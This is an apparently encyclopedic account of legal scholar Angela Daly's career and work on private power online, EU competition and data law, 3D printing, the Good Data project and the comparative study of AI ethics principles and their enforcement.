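# Angela Daly: career and work in law and technology

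## Education and the doctorate on private power online, to 2016

Angela Daly is a legal scholar from Glasgow who studies how law governs data and digital technologies, including artificial intelligence. She held research posts at two Australian universities, Swinburne and Queensland University of Technology, before moving to the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2018. She later moved to the University of Strathclyde in Scotland, and then to the University of Dundee in 2021. She is now Professor of Law at the University of Newcastle in Australia, according to the University of Newcastle's *Ms Angela Daly*, and a visiting professor at Warwick Law School in England, according to Open Rights Group's *Angela Daly*.

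Her work is socio-legal research, the study of law together with the social, economic and political conditions in which it operates. Socio-legal scholars read statutes and judgments to establish what the rules are, as traditional lawyers do, but they also study who pressed for those rules, who enforces them, and what happens to people the rules fail to protect. In the Academy of Social Sciences interview *Professor Angela Daly*, she says the approach helps explain the role of law in regulating technology, "along with its limitations", which were the main subject of her doctorate.

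### Training and early policy work

Daly studied law at Balliol College, Oxford, graduating in 2006, and took a master's degree at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2007, according to the University of Dundee. In 2009 she went to the European University Institute (EUI), a graduate university just outside Florence, where she completed a second master's in 2010 and stayed for the doctorate. The Paris degree was in French and European law and the EUI master's in comparative, European and international law, according to Queensland University of Technology's *Dr Angela Daly*.

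Daly defended her thesis, *Mind the gap* (2015), on 3 March 2015, according to its library record. Giorgio Monti supervised her, and the other examiners were Giovanni Sartor of the EUI, Lilian Edwards of Strathclyde and Chris Marsden of Sussex. She had moved to Australia before she finished, and the Wheeler Centre's *Angela Daly* describes her as completing the doctorate while working at Swinburne. The thesis later shared the 2013–2015 Calamandrei Frosini prize for the best thesis in legal informatics and information law.

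She had also worked outside universities, as a policy adviser at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and unpaid for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco organisation that campaigns for digital rights, such as privacy and free expression in the use of digital technology. EFF's *Angela Daly*, her profile on the foundation's site, lists her as a former International Legal Fellow and places her in San Francisco in early 2012, when she was a visiting researcher at Stanford. It also lists the Ofcom job, so that probably came earlier. Her thesis draws on the points of view of both the regulator and those who campaign for users of communications services.

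### The legal background

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, governs how companies with market power may behave. In the European Union (EU), a company may dominate a market, but it breaks the law if it abuses that position, for instance by shutting rivals out of a neighbouring market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates after the conduct has occurred and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

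Ex ante rules are duties that lawmakers or regulators set in advance for a market or a company. For example, a regulator may require a telephone company to let competitors use its lines, even if the company has never harmed anyone. The difference matters in fast-moving markets because a case about past conduct can take years, and rivals may have left the market by the time it ends.

Data protection law limits how organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people. When Daly wrote her thesis, the main EU law on this dated from 1995; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in May 2018. Fundamental rights, which in the EU include privacy and free expression, mainly restrain governments. Daly's argument starts from the fact that neither body of law focuses mainly on corporate size.

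### The argument of the thesis and the book

Hart published the thesis in 2016 as *Private Power, Online Information Flows and EU Law*. Daly uses "private power" to mean economic power that lets companies shape what people can do or find online. She examines "choke-points", where a few companies, which she calls gatekeepers, can start, stop or steer a flow of information. She argues that EU law leaves users exposed to these gatekeepers.

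Daly uses user autonomy as her standard for showing that something is missing from the law. In *Private Power Online*, a blog post for the book's launch, she defines it as internet users' economic interests and fundamental rights taken together. She wants it to replace consumer welfare, the usual goal of modern competition law, which officials assess largely through prices and other measurable quantities. Suppose a phone maker removes a news app from its store for political reasons. The phone still costs the same and works as well, so little has happened on a narrow reading of consumer welfare, but by Daly's standard the owner has lost something the law ought to protect.

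The standard is attractive but imprecise. Patricia Aufderheide, a communication scholar at American University, reviewed the book in 2017 and found it refreshing that Daly stated her values openly, since every system of regulation contains some. She also pointed out that user autonomy still needs a working definition, which requires an account of who the users are as a public. David Mangan, of City Law School in London, made much the same complaint in his 2018 review, writing that the principle is easy to endorse but hard to carry out. For instance, the standard combines users' interests in privacy and in access to information, but it does not settle what a regulator should do when one user's privacy conflicts with another's access.

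Daly applies it to four case studies: internet provision, search engines, mobile devices with their app stores, and cloud computing. The issue in internet provision is net neutrality, the principle that the company supplying a connection should not block, slow or favour particular traffic. In cloud computing, people keep their data on a company's machines and may struggle to move it elsewhere. For each case she examines dominance, then privacy and data protection, then free expression. She finds ex ante rules only in internet provision, and those were left over from the privatisation of telephone companies that began in the 1980s. In the other three cases, competition law has to serve as a "legal regime of last resort".

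She attributes the gaps to neoliberalism, by which she means the view that the state may impose ex ante rules only once a market has failed. Large companies then lobby legislators and regulators to keep it that way. She says this causes a long delay between people identifying a problem and anyone proposing a rule, as happened with net neutrality. (She and her co-authors later brought a similar suspicion to AI ethics principles, the voluntary lists of values that companies and governments publish.) Governments had a further reason to hold back. In an interview from her Swinburne years, Brown's *Angela Daly*, she argued that the data companies gather for profit is also very convenient for state surveillance, so the arrangement suits both sides.

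Daly reasons that if the causes lie outside the law, the immediate remedies should too. She ends each case study by proposing "quick fixes", mostly peer-to-peer tools, which connect users' computers directly without a company in between. Her suggestions include encryption, user cooperatives and mesh networks, where neighbouring devices pass data along without a central provider. Mangan quotes her conceding that these fixes "are not perfect", while arguing that they are available immediately and already embody the values she wants. In the blog post, she says that legal reform is still necessary and that the book does not provide it.

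This is the weakest part of the book. Aufderheide objected that Daly's proposals made little reference to real attempts to carry them out. Users have been slow to protect their own data, American companies have obstructed municipal and cooperative broadband, and mesh networks remain rare outside the military and a few places in developing countries. Aufderheide thought political action at least as important as self-help. Daly herself told Brown that opting out of data collection on a smartphone was by then "pretty much impossible", and that opting out altogether meant opting out of society. Tools that demand effort and skill therefore seem unlikely to help most people avoid it.

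Other reviewers were warm about Daly's *Private Power, Online Information Flows and EU Law*, at least in the extracts used in its publicity. W. Gregory Voss (2017) called the book very readable and recommended it to internet scholars of every speciality. Heiko Richter (2017), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, placed it in an emerging literature that treats private power as a distinct phenomenon, and thought this literature was helping to drive a shift in regulation, if "in slow motion". Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so these are poor evidence of what either reviewer disliked. In *New Book* (2017), Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a competition lawyer who overlapped with Daly in Florence, welcomed the book before reading it and remarked that her views were "not always in line with mine".

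### Google search as a worked example

The argument is easiest to check for search, because the Commission was investigating Google while Daly wrote, in a case it had opened in November 2010. The complainants, including the British price-comparison site Foundem, alleged that Google pushed specialised search services like theirs down its results page while giving its own services the best places. *The Google case*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, illustrates the issue with a shopper who types "women's running shoes" and sees a row of pictures with prices at the top of the screen, supplied by Google's own shopping service. A rival site with a better offer may be further down, where few people look.

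The rival loses business and the shopper may miss a cheaper pair of shoes, but Daly was more interested in other losses. People reach much of the web through a search engine, so a page that Google ranks very low is in practice unavailable to most of them. Daly regarded the active exclusion of relevant information as a kind of censorship. Users cannot see how the ranking works. Google also collects data about them, and they have few serious alternatives if they object. The European Commission (2015) put Google's share of general search above 90% in most of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The data also strengthens Google's dominance, because records of past searches improve later results and a new competitor has no such records.

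Competition law gave the Commission a way to act on Google's treatment of rivals, but Daly had doubts even about this. In 2014, when a settlement looked likely, she noted that Google's conduct did not fit the recognised types of abuse, because it had dealt with its competitors on terms they disliked rather than refusing to deal with them. She thought the European courts might well side with Google if the case reached judgment. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission had already closed its inquiry in 2013 after finding that Google changed its results page mainly to improve the product.

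Data protection law covers part of the second loss. Authorities in the Netherlands, Spain and France held that Google's 2012 privacy policy, under which it pooled users' data across its services, broke their laws. But such rules mostly govern how a company collects data and, according to Aufderheide's summary of the book, do not fundamentally block Google's collection. The right to free expression helps even less, because it chiefly protects people from the state and Google is a private company. In the United States it may even protect Google, if judges treat search results as the company's own speech. Daly added that officials could have used merger control, the power to stop one company buying another, before Google had acquired so many related services. The secrecy of the ranking and users' lack of alternatives therefore remained largely outside the law.

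The settlement collapsed, and in April 2015, six weeks after Daly's defence, the Commission issued formal charges. It fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Competition law thus proved more flexible than Daly had expected in 2014. Her broader complaint held up better. In openDemocracy's *Governing Google*, she observed that the Commission had said very little about users' digital rights during the investigation, and explained that officials struggle to fit such values into a largely quantitative analysis. Her article on the 2017 decision, *Beyond ‘hipster antitrust’* (2017), takes its title from a nickname for scholars who want competition law to pursue wider social aims. She found Google's data collection and the transparency of its algorithms still unresolved, and questioned who would benefit from the decision. She argued that even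 a reformed competition law could not solve these problems without help from regulation and consumer law. This was a change of emphasis from the book, in which she had largely set consumer law aside as slow to deal with digital matters.

### The test of the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, allows the Commission to designate very large technology companies as gatekeepers and places a list of ex ante duties on them. The Commission can demand a change without first showing that a practice harmed anyone. In 2016, Daly found that three of her four case studies lacked this kind of rule.

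The Act fills much of the gap for two of them. A designated search engine may not rank its owner's services above those of rivals, conduct that the Commission took almost seven years to punish in the Google case. Gatekeepers that control a phone's operating system must allow other app stores. Gatekeepers must also get consent before combining a person's data across services, and let users take their data elsewhere. The Act can cover cloud computing, but the Commission's first designations, in September 2023, included no cloud service. The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, became gatekeepers for other services. Internet provision remains under telecoms law and the EU's net neutrality rules of 2015.

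User autonomy is still not the legal standard. The Act's stated aims are fair and contestable markets, meaning ones newcomers can realistically enter, and many of its duties are owed to other businesses. Article 6(11), for example, requires Google to give competing search engines access to its search data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising any personal data. This targets the data advantage Daly had identified. Users gain only if a competitor then builds something better or more private. Meanwhile, more companies hold records of what people searched for, so users' privacy depends heavily on the anonymisation.

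The Act also poses a problem for Daly's explanation of the gaps. If neoliberal policy and corporate lobbying kept ex ante rules out, their influence had weakened by 2022. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that opposes the Act, agrees that it was a real break and contrasts its outright prohibitions and new objectives with ordinary competition law. Daly did allow for an exception when lawmakers decide the market has failed, and one could reply that this is what happened, but an explanation that fits both outcomes does not predict much. Her point about delay is better supported. The Commission opened the Google case in 2010, and the new duties did not bind Google until March 2024.

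Enforcement has also been slow, though it is under way. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* reports that the Commission concluded Google had not done enough on search data and opened a specification procedure, in which officials spell out what a company must do to comply. The article compares the duty with US judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 order that Google share search data with competitors.

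## Australia: 3D printing, digital rights and the Good Data book with Monique Mann and Kate Devitt

Daly was a postdoctoral research fellow at Swinburne in Melbourne, in the Digital Society programme of its Institute for Social Research. She had moved to the law faculty at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane by March 2016, when Digital Rights Watch's *New group launches to protect online rights* (2016) listed her as a Vice-Chancellor's Research Fellow there. She later became a senior research fellow and senior lecturer, according to her Policy Forum profile, and left for Hong Kong in mid-2018.

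Digital Rights Watch campaigns for digital rights in Australia. Several organisations were already doing so when it was founded, including Electronic Frontiers Australia, the Australian Privacy Foundation and the consumer group Choice, but nothing brought them together, as Digital Rights Watch (2016) explained in slides for the RightsCon conference. The founders therefore set it up as an umbrella body to support and publicise the others' work. Open Rights Group calls Daly a founding member, and by 2018 she sat on the board of directors. The first deputy chair, Nicolas Suzor, was a legal scholar at QUT who also wrote with Daly. In its first year the group registered as a national charity and sent submissions to several inquiries, according to its *DRW annual report 2016* (2017).

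### Copying objects from files

Daly's doctoral work concerned companies that control the points through which information has to pass. 3D printing raised the possibility that people could make things without going through any such point of control. A 3D printer builds a solid object from a digital design file, usually in thin layers of plastic or metal. Someone with the file, a printer and the material can copy a toy or a spare part at home. Enthusiasts expected this to weaken governments and intellectual property law (patents, copyright and similar rights). Daly (2016), in *Socio-legal aspects of the 3D printing revolution*, considered this expectation premature.

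She agreed that, in theory, the technology could disrupt the law. In a follow-up chapter, Daly (2020) separates problems with how laws are designed from problems with enforcing them. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for mass production, in which factories make finished goods and shops sell them. Product liability law, which decides who pays when a defective product injures someone, puts the cost on the party best able to bear it, normally a manufacturer. If a hobbyist posts a design for a bicycle part online, and a stranger prints it and is hurt when it snaps, there is no manufacturer to pay. Similarly, UK patent law allows people to copy an invention privately for non-commercial purposes, which costs patent owners little as long as few people can do it.

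Enforcement depends on mass production too. Authorities and rights holders usually act against a factory, an importer or a shop, and home printing bypasses all of them. But Daly points out that new intermediaries soon appeared, including the design-sharing site Thingiverse, the printing service Shapeways and the printer manufacturers. Governments could regulate these companies, although patent law in many countries still lacks rules suited to them. American copyright law, by contrast, has for years had a procedure for taking down infringing material from websites.

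In practice, she found much less disruption. Information Law and Policy Centre's *The socio-legal aspects of 3D printing* (2016) records in its account of the book's London launch that printers cost around £500 at the time, yet far fewer people owned one than owned a computer. MakerBot, a leading maker of home printers, laid off a fifth of its staff in 2015 and turned from consumers to schools and professionals. Established companies also adopted the technology, including the toy company Mattel, which announced a printer for under $300 that let children make figurines, so that customers who might have copied its characters would do so using its own product. Daly concluded that 3D printing was leading to neither "total chaos" nor "total control".

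The American group Defense Distributed released plans for the Liberator, a gun whose parts a consumer 3D printer can make with some difficulty. In November 2015, New South Wales made possessing such plans a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Daly doubted that the evidence justified the law. She knew of two reported police finds of printed gun parts elsewhere in Australia, and most members of a Senate committee had seen no need for new laws. However, in an initial study of media reports in 2018, she and Monique Mann found that Australian police detected printed guns relatively often.

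Daly's argument from low take-up works better for copyright than for guns. A toy company loses little if a few hundred people print its characters, but a single printed gun can kill someone. She partly accepted this point, writing that a significant minority of users might be enough to warrant legal reform.

The reviewer for IPKat (2016), a blog on intellectual property law, called the book excellent but objected to two of its themes. The first was the "end of scarcity", which the reviewer considered impossible because recycling wastes material and even digital goods take time and electricity. This objection seems misplaced, because Daly describes such claims as premature in the passage the reviewer quotes. The second was the comparison with the internet, which the reviewer thought failed because printed objects are physical. This objection is fairer, since anyone can copy a song in seconds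 for almost nothing, while printing an object takes a machine, material and time. But the difference also helps to explain Daly's main conclusion, that home printing had spread slowly.

She then led a study for the UK Intellectual Property Office, *3D Printing and Intellectual Property Futures* (Birtchnell, Daly and colleagues, 2018), which tested this conclusion in six countries. Her colleagues were Thomas Birtchnell, who worked in a geography school, Thierry Rayna, a professor of innovation management, and Ludmila Striukova, a professor of strategy. The team held workshops in Moscow, Shenzhen, Singapore, Paris, London and the Indian city of Roorkee. At each one, between five and fifteen experts in 3D printing or intellectual property discussed trends so far, imagined an ideal future and worked backwards to the steps that might lead there.

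The team found no fundamental threat to intellectual property in any of the six countries. Rules on medical devices, product liability and workplace safety sometimes mattered more to the industry. In a summary for the research centre CREATe, Daly explained that participants in Russia and the Asian countries leaned towards a future with conventional intellectual property, while those in Britain and France were more open to free sharing of designs. The team saw no pressing need for reform, but recommended that lawmakers clarify some open questions, such as when someone is liable for helping others to infringe. The workshops are reasonable evidence of what worried people in the field, but not of how much copying was going on. Some participants also worked in the industry and had little reason to describe it as a threat.

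### Rights without enforcement

Monique Mann has a doctorate from Griffith University and studies surveillance and police technology, including biometrics, which identifies people by features such as their faces. According to QUT, she was a research fellow in technology and regulation in its law faculty and a director of the Australian Privacy Foundation. She then moved to Deakin University in Melbourne, and Internet Policy Review now lists her as a senior lecturer in criminology at Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand. Daly had mostly written about companies, and Mann brought detailed knowledge of how police and intelligence agencies use data.

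*The limits of (digital) constitutionalism* (Mann, Daly and colleagues, 2017), published in the *International Communication Gazette* in 2018, examines what public commitments to online privacy had achieved in Australia. Mann and Daly wrote it with Suzor and Michael Wilson, a doctoral student at QUT. "Digital constitutionalism" refers to attempts to set out rights and limits on power for the internet, much as a constitution does for a state. International bodies, governments, companies and campaigners have written declarations of this kind. Almost none are binding, and the main exception is Brazil's Marco Civil, an internet rights law.

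In 2015 Australia joined the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promise to protect rights online. The coalition cannot enforce the promise. Australia is also the only Western-style liberal democracy with neither a full set of constitutional rights nor a national bill of rights, so its judges can do little when a statute invades privacy. In 2014, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of customers' communications, because it violated fundamental rights. The following year Australia's Parliament passed a data retention law based on that directive.

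The four authors examined government policy papers and parliamentary reports from 2004 to 2016. Officials sometimes described privacy and security as competing interests to be balanced, and sometimes as complementary, for example when they discussed identity theft. Both descriptions led to more power for the state, because officials always saw the threat as coming from criminals or technology, never from government surveillance. They promised that new powers would be necessary and proportionate without explaining how anyone would measure this. After the data retention law limited access to a few agencies, others got around this safeguard by sending their requests for records through the Australian Federal Police.

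One of Mann and colleagues' examples is mistaken. They ridicule a parliamentary committee for saying that the primary objective of data retention was to protect privacy, but the sentence they quote comes from a 2013 report, written before Parliament had a data retention bill in front of it, and refers to the "current legislation governing access to communications". Australia also made its coalition promise near the end of the period, so most of the documents cannot show that officials ignored it. They also acknowledge that Britain and the United States, which have stronger courts, fell short of the same promise. Enforceable rights let people challenge surveillance, as the EU case shows, but do not stop governments from attempting it.

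In *(Big) Data and the North-in-South*, Mann and Daly (2019) focus on the people these practices affect most. The "Global North" usually means the rich, powerful countries and the "Global South" the poorer, often formerly colonised ones. Mann and Daly call Australia "North-in-South" because it belongs to the first group but lies geographically among the second. Using five Australian examples, they argue that the same division also exists within the country. Australia began as a British settler colony and, in their view, still treats Indigenous peoples and its Asia-Pacific neighbours in colonial ways, now partly through data.

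Health data illustrates the claim. A national advisory group on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health information had long advised the government on the use of such data. The group was disbanded in a 2017 review of committees, just as the government was planning to make official data more widely available, and no national body replaced it. Indigenous peoples thus lost influence over data. Whether "colonialism" is the best name for this depends partly on how much weight one gives to officials' past use of censuses to control Indigenous peoples and their land.

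### Good Data

Daly and Mann had by then spent years criticising such practices as academics and activists. In late 2017 they started the Good Data project with S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist also at QUT. By the time their book appeared in January 2019, Devitt was researching social and ethical robotics for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, according to the editors' own biographies. She is the first author of the two short texts in which the editors state their principles and explain what they mean by "good".

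The project began with a workshop for academics, activists and people from government and industry. In *Good Data*, Daly, Devitt and Mann (2019) write that it grew out of "frustration and depression" with their own critical work, because they had never presented a positive alternative. They had plenty to criticise, including "robo-debt", an automated scheme that sent debt notices to thousands of welfare recipients. But they reasoned that if digital technology was here to stay, critics should say how they wanted people to use it. In *Introducing... Good Data*, which announced the book, Daly rejected both the "Bad Data dystopia" and a complete retreat from technology. The project also partly answered Aufderheide's complaint that Daly's remedies in the Hart book made little reference to real attempts.

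The book is free to download and has 20 chapters, including the introduction. The introduction and a group of manifestos come first, followed by chapters on justice, open and shared data, activism and research, and smart cities and homes. One of the justice chapters examines software that predicts whether domestic violence offenders in Australia will reoffend. Redesigning the model to discriminate less against Indigenous people made its predictions less accurate, and the chapter argues that designers should state such trade-offs openly.

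The chapter on Indigenous data sovereignty begins from the right of Indigenous peoples to decide how others collect and use data about them, their land and their ways of life. Raymond Lovett and colleagues, all Indigenous scholars, give the example of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. In the 1990s a university researcher took DNA samples from more than 400 members for a diabetes study. The study found no genetic link, and the researcher later directed schizophrenia research using the same samples. The tribe sued, alleging misuse and a lack of informed consent, and the parties settled. The Havasupai and other tribes still ban genetic research.

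Canada's First Nations had developed an answer to this kind of problem, known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns the data about its people, controls how researchers collect and use it, can always consult it, and keeps it within its own jurisdiction. Such rules would have required the Arizona researcher to go back to the tribe before starting the second study. Removing names from the samples would not have been enough, because a finding about schizophrenia could stigmatise the whole tribe, including members who gave no sample. Ordinary data protection law tends not to address this harm because it deals mainly with individuals. The model has also worked in practice, since First Nations organisations in Canada design, run and analyse their own regional health survey.

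Miren Gutiérrez's chapter defends "good enough data", meaning data that ordinary people create and interpret for a social purpose, even though it lacks the controls of official statistics. Her example is the Human Rights Investigation Lab at Berkeley, which used the Syrian Archive, a collection of material documenting the war, to categorise chemical attacks on a Syrian city as evidence of violations of international law. No government was likely to supply a complete record of those attacks. The data is good enough if it can support a legal investigation and investigators admit its gaps. That seems sensible for opening a case, but a court would need more to convict anyone, so whether the data is good enough has to be judged again at each stage.

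In *Principles of 'Good Data'*, Devitt, Mann and Daly drew 15 principles from the book's chapters. The first is that the people described by data, rather than those in power, should direct its collection and use. Others support communal sharing, strong encryption, explicit definitions of fairness and respect for the natural world. The editors later grouped the principles under community, rights, usability and politics, and Daly and her co-authors then applied these headings to AI.

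The book probably does not define "good" tightly enough to guide a decision. The editors were "deliberately agnostic" about the word when they invited chapters, since they wanted contributors from many cultures and professions. The book's principles can also conflict. If a community energy group wanted electricity readings from every house on a street to plan a shared battery, the principle of communal sharing would favour releasing them. But the readings would also reveal when each house is empty, and the principle that people must control their own data would favour a household that refused. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge the tension between openness and privacy. They say that good data should be open unless there are ethical reasons to withhold it, but this does not settle whether the household's privacy is reason enough.

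The editors gave a fuller answer that October in *Principles of Good Data* (Devitt, Mann and Daly, 2019), which adopts a "hybrid moral theory" in which some values, such as tolerance, may hold everywhere while others vary between cultures. People must therefore decide what is good case by case, and should seek out the views of those with the least power. This works where one side is clearly weaker. Under this approach, the Arizona researcher would have gone back to the Havasupai. It helps much less on the street, where neighbours of equal standing disagree, and "user autonomy" in Daly's first book had the same weakness. The editors also tie good data to "progressive political action", so they are less agnostic than they first suggested. A reader with other politics could accept the principles on encryption and consent but reject the aim of dismantling existing power structures.

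They also acknowledged that the book has no chapter from Africa and is entirely in English, and they wanted more on how bad practices affect people who face several kinds of discrimination at once. Anna Carlson, who assisted the project, warned in BigDataSur's *Imagining 'Good' Data* (2018) that visions of good technology from the Global North, such as the enthusiasm for blockchain, need to take account of the history of technology elsewhere.

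The larger gap in the Good Data principles is that they are not enforceable. In the article on digital constitutionalism, Daly and Mann had concluded that the language of rights is largely meaningless when no one can enforce it. Yet the book's editors, two of them from a law faculty, wrote that they did not think law and regulation were the solution. They saw promise in the GDPR's requirement that organisations build data protection into their systems from the start, but questioned how well engineers could turn it into working designs.

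## Hong Kong and Strathclyde, 2018 to 2021: comparing AI ethics principles and finding them insufficient

Daly joined the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in June 2018. She was an assistant professor by March 2019, when CUHK Faculty of Law (2019) advertised a seminar on the *Good Data* book whose topics included whether the GDPR was good data law. In September 2019 she returned to Scotland as a senior lecturer at Strathclyde, in Glasgow, where she co-directed the Centre for Internet Law and Policy. She later became a reader, the rank below professor, and an associate dean responsible for sharing research with organisations outside the university, according to the University of Dundee. She also led a project on regulating sustainable digital energy technology, according to the University of Strathclyde.

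In these years Daly mainly studied the AI ethics principles that companies and governments had begun to publish in large numbers. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 36 prominent lists, two from 2014 and 16 from 2018. A typical principle is that AI systems should treat all people fairly. Daly wanted to know whether anyone could enforce such principles, a question the Good Data principles had also left unanswered.

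### A comparison of governments' principles

*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) compared what governments and others had published on the subject by June 2019. Daly's co-authors were Mann; Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at Tübingen; Li Hui, of the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science; Vidushi Marda, a lawyer in Bangalore who worked for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19; Ben Wagner, who studied technology and human rights in Vienna; Wei Wang, a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong; and Saskia Witteborn, a communication scholar at CUHK. A CUHK grant paid for the research, and the team presented it at a workshop there a week before publishing the report.

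The authors chose places they already knew: the EU, Germany, Austria, the UK, India, China, Hong Kong, the United States and Australia. For each, they summarised initiatives that their creators described as AI ethics or AI governance. They considered only narrow AI, meaning software built for one task, such as recognising faces. This definition covered most AI in use in 2019, but not the general-purpose chatbots that spread from late 2022. They acknowledged that they did not cover Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Russia, or Indigenous and religious views of AI.

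They found the EU and China furthest ahead. An EU group of 52 experts had published guidelines in April 2019 with seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI. In China, three sets of principles appeared in May and June alone. One of them included "agile governance", which means that officials should deal with problems as they arise because legislation takes too long. In the United States, companies and non-profit organisations had done more than the federal government until February 2019. India had no principles, although a government task force had picked out ten sectors in which to use AI.

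This ranking measures how much each government had published, which is a poor guide to its behaviour. The profile of China describes its principles in detail but omits the state's use of AI for surveillance. According to his biography in the report, Li also regularly helped draft Chinese government strategies on AI. This gave the team unusual knowledge of Chinese policy, but he was not a neutral judge of it.

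Smaller countries tended to follow larger ones. Australia's draft framework relied mostly on foreign case studies and, according to a group of Australian privacy experts, misunderstood the country's own privacy law. Members of Austria's government had shown interest in pooling citizens' data and selling it to the highest bidder to attract researchers, despite an evident conflict with the GDPR. Daly and colleagues inferred that small countries might accept less ethical projects to win investment, though one Austrian idea that was never carried out is thin evidence for this.

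The lists were much alike. Transparency, explainability and accountability kept recurring, and Hagendorff thought this was partly because such values are the easiest for engineers to express mathematically. Few lists covered the energy and raw materials that AI consumes, or whether an organisation should use AI at all, and almost none were legally binding.

### From ethics washing to law washing

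Wagner had warned in 2018 that companies might use ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. This became known as ethics washing. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Ben Green (2021) defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid rules that would require real concessions. The EU's expert group soon faced the charge. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in a German newspaper that the final guidelines had dropped "red lines", which would have set non-negotiable limits on the use of AI. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world.

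Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues revised the report for Cambridge University Press as *AI, Governance and Ethics*, which examined whether binding law could remedy the problems with voluntary principles. Witteborn was no longer an author, and the chapter left out the separate profiles of the UK, Austria and Hong Kong. It concentrated on government initiatives as of mid-2020 and on whether anyone could enforce them. By then Australia had settled on eight voluntary principles, while China and the EU had begun turning parts of theirs into law.

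The chapter's main example is *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that President Trump signed in February 2019. Unlike nearly everything else in the comparison, it had legal force. One of its five principles was to protect civil liberties and privacy. But the order bound federal agencies rather than the companies that make or sell AI, and it also directed officials to look for ways to reduce barriers to using the technology.

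The White House published draft guidance under the order in January 2020, telling agencies to weigh the effect of any new rule on innovation, to consider voluntary standards instead, and to avoid "a precautionary approach". The guidance would have made it harder, for example, for an agency to require employers to test hiring software for bias before using it, because the agency would have had to justify slowing innovation before it had firm evidence of harm. The order was therefore enforceable, but it mostly enforced restraint in regulating. The chapter notes that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, might have had a way around this, because it went on proposing rules for medical AI and could present them as clarifications of rules it already had.

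Daly and colleagues use the term "law washing" for the problem that a legally binding instrument can still fail to stop unethical uses of AI. They conclude that we have to judge a rule's substance as well as its legal form.

The conclusion is sound, but the term "law washing" is too broad. No law prevents every abuse, so read literally, the term covers almost any statute. "Washing" also implies a false appearance, and the executive order was fairly open about favouring industry. The order fits the term only to the extent that its language on civil liberties reassured people without protecting them. A more useful test would be whom a law binds, what it forbids and what happens to those who break it. San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city agencies, which the first report had mentioned, does better on this test because it prohibits a specific use, though the city's police were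 apparently not using the technology when the ban passed.

### What has become law since

The comparison correctly identified the EU and China as the places where binding law would come first, but its finding that almost nothing was binding is now out of date for both. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It bans some uses, places duties on "high-risk" systems and allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. China has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI since 2022.

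The AI Act also complicates the charge of ethics washing. In June 2019 the expert group followed its guidelines with recommendations, including a ban on using AI for the "mass scoring" of individuals. Daly and colleagues doubted at the time that EU institutions would act on these. The Act does ban social scoring, and its preamble refers to the group's seven principles, so voluntary ethics preceded regulation and probably helped to shape it. China's rules support the point about substance. They require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which is enforceable but restricts what people can read and write.

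The United States still has no general federal law on AI, although several states have passed their own AI laws. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and told agencies to revisit measures taken under it, so a new president can remove principles that rest on an executive order. Australia proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, but its national AI plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

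India published AI principles in 2021, as expected in the chapter, and passed a data protection law in 2023. That law is perhaps a better example of law washing than the American order, because it appears to protect people's data but lets the government, which has the most power over them, exempt its own agencies.

### Good Data as an alternative

Neither ethics principles nor legal force had proved sufficient, so Daly returned to the idea she had developed with Devitt and Mann in Australia. In *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021), the three argue that most principles judge an AI system in isolation, so a system can meet their standards for reliability, transparency and fairness even if the organisation using it is behaving unjustly. They want to ask who holds power over the data and who gains from it.

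They organise their answer under the four headings into which they had grouped the book's principles, and call these "pillars":

- **Community:** communities should be able to build AI for their own purposes, as well as direct how others use data about them.
- **Rights:** AI should respect human rights and the natural world, including animals and plants, and its makers should count its environmental cost.
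- **Usability:** data should be fit for its purpose, fair, transparent and gathered with consent. A community should not have to depend on outside experts to keep its systems running.
- **Politics:** data should help citizens to challenge existing political and economic power, and they need encryption and anonymity to do so safely.

The pillars also allow for the conclusion that nobody should use AI for a given task. Most ethics principles take for granted that a system will exist and address how to improve it. Daly, Devitt and Mann would first ask whether to build it, and whether to collect the data at all.

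The Cambridge chapter illustrates the difference with a national facial recognition system for the police, which India's home ministry announced in July 2019. The system would draw on security cameras, police raids and newspapers to identify criminals. It had no basis in legislation. That December, during protests against changes to citizenship law, Delhi police reportedly used facial recognition to pick out "habitual protestors". The home minister later said the technology had identified more than a thousand rioters.

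Daly, Devitt and Mann did not apply their pillars to this system, but a critic could. It would fail on community because the people in the photographs had no say in how police used them. It would also fail on rights, because India's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that any intrusion on privacy must have a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate, and the Cambridge chapter describes the system as a direct violation of that test. On usability, the critic could object that nobody in the crowd had consented and that old or blurred pictures might lead to wrongful arrests. Under the politics pillar, making the system more accurate would make it worse, because the police could identify more of the people protesting against the government, although many ethics principles would count fewer errors as progress. The critic would probably conclude that the police should not have the system.

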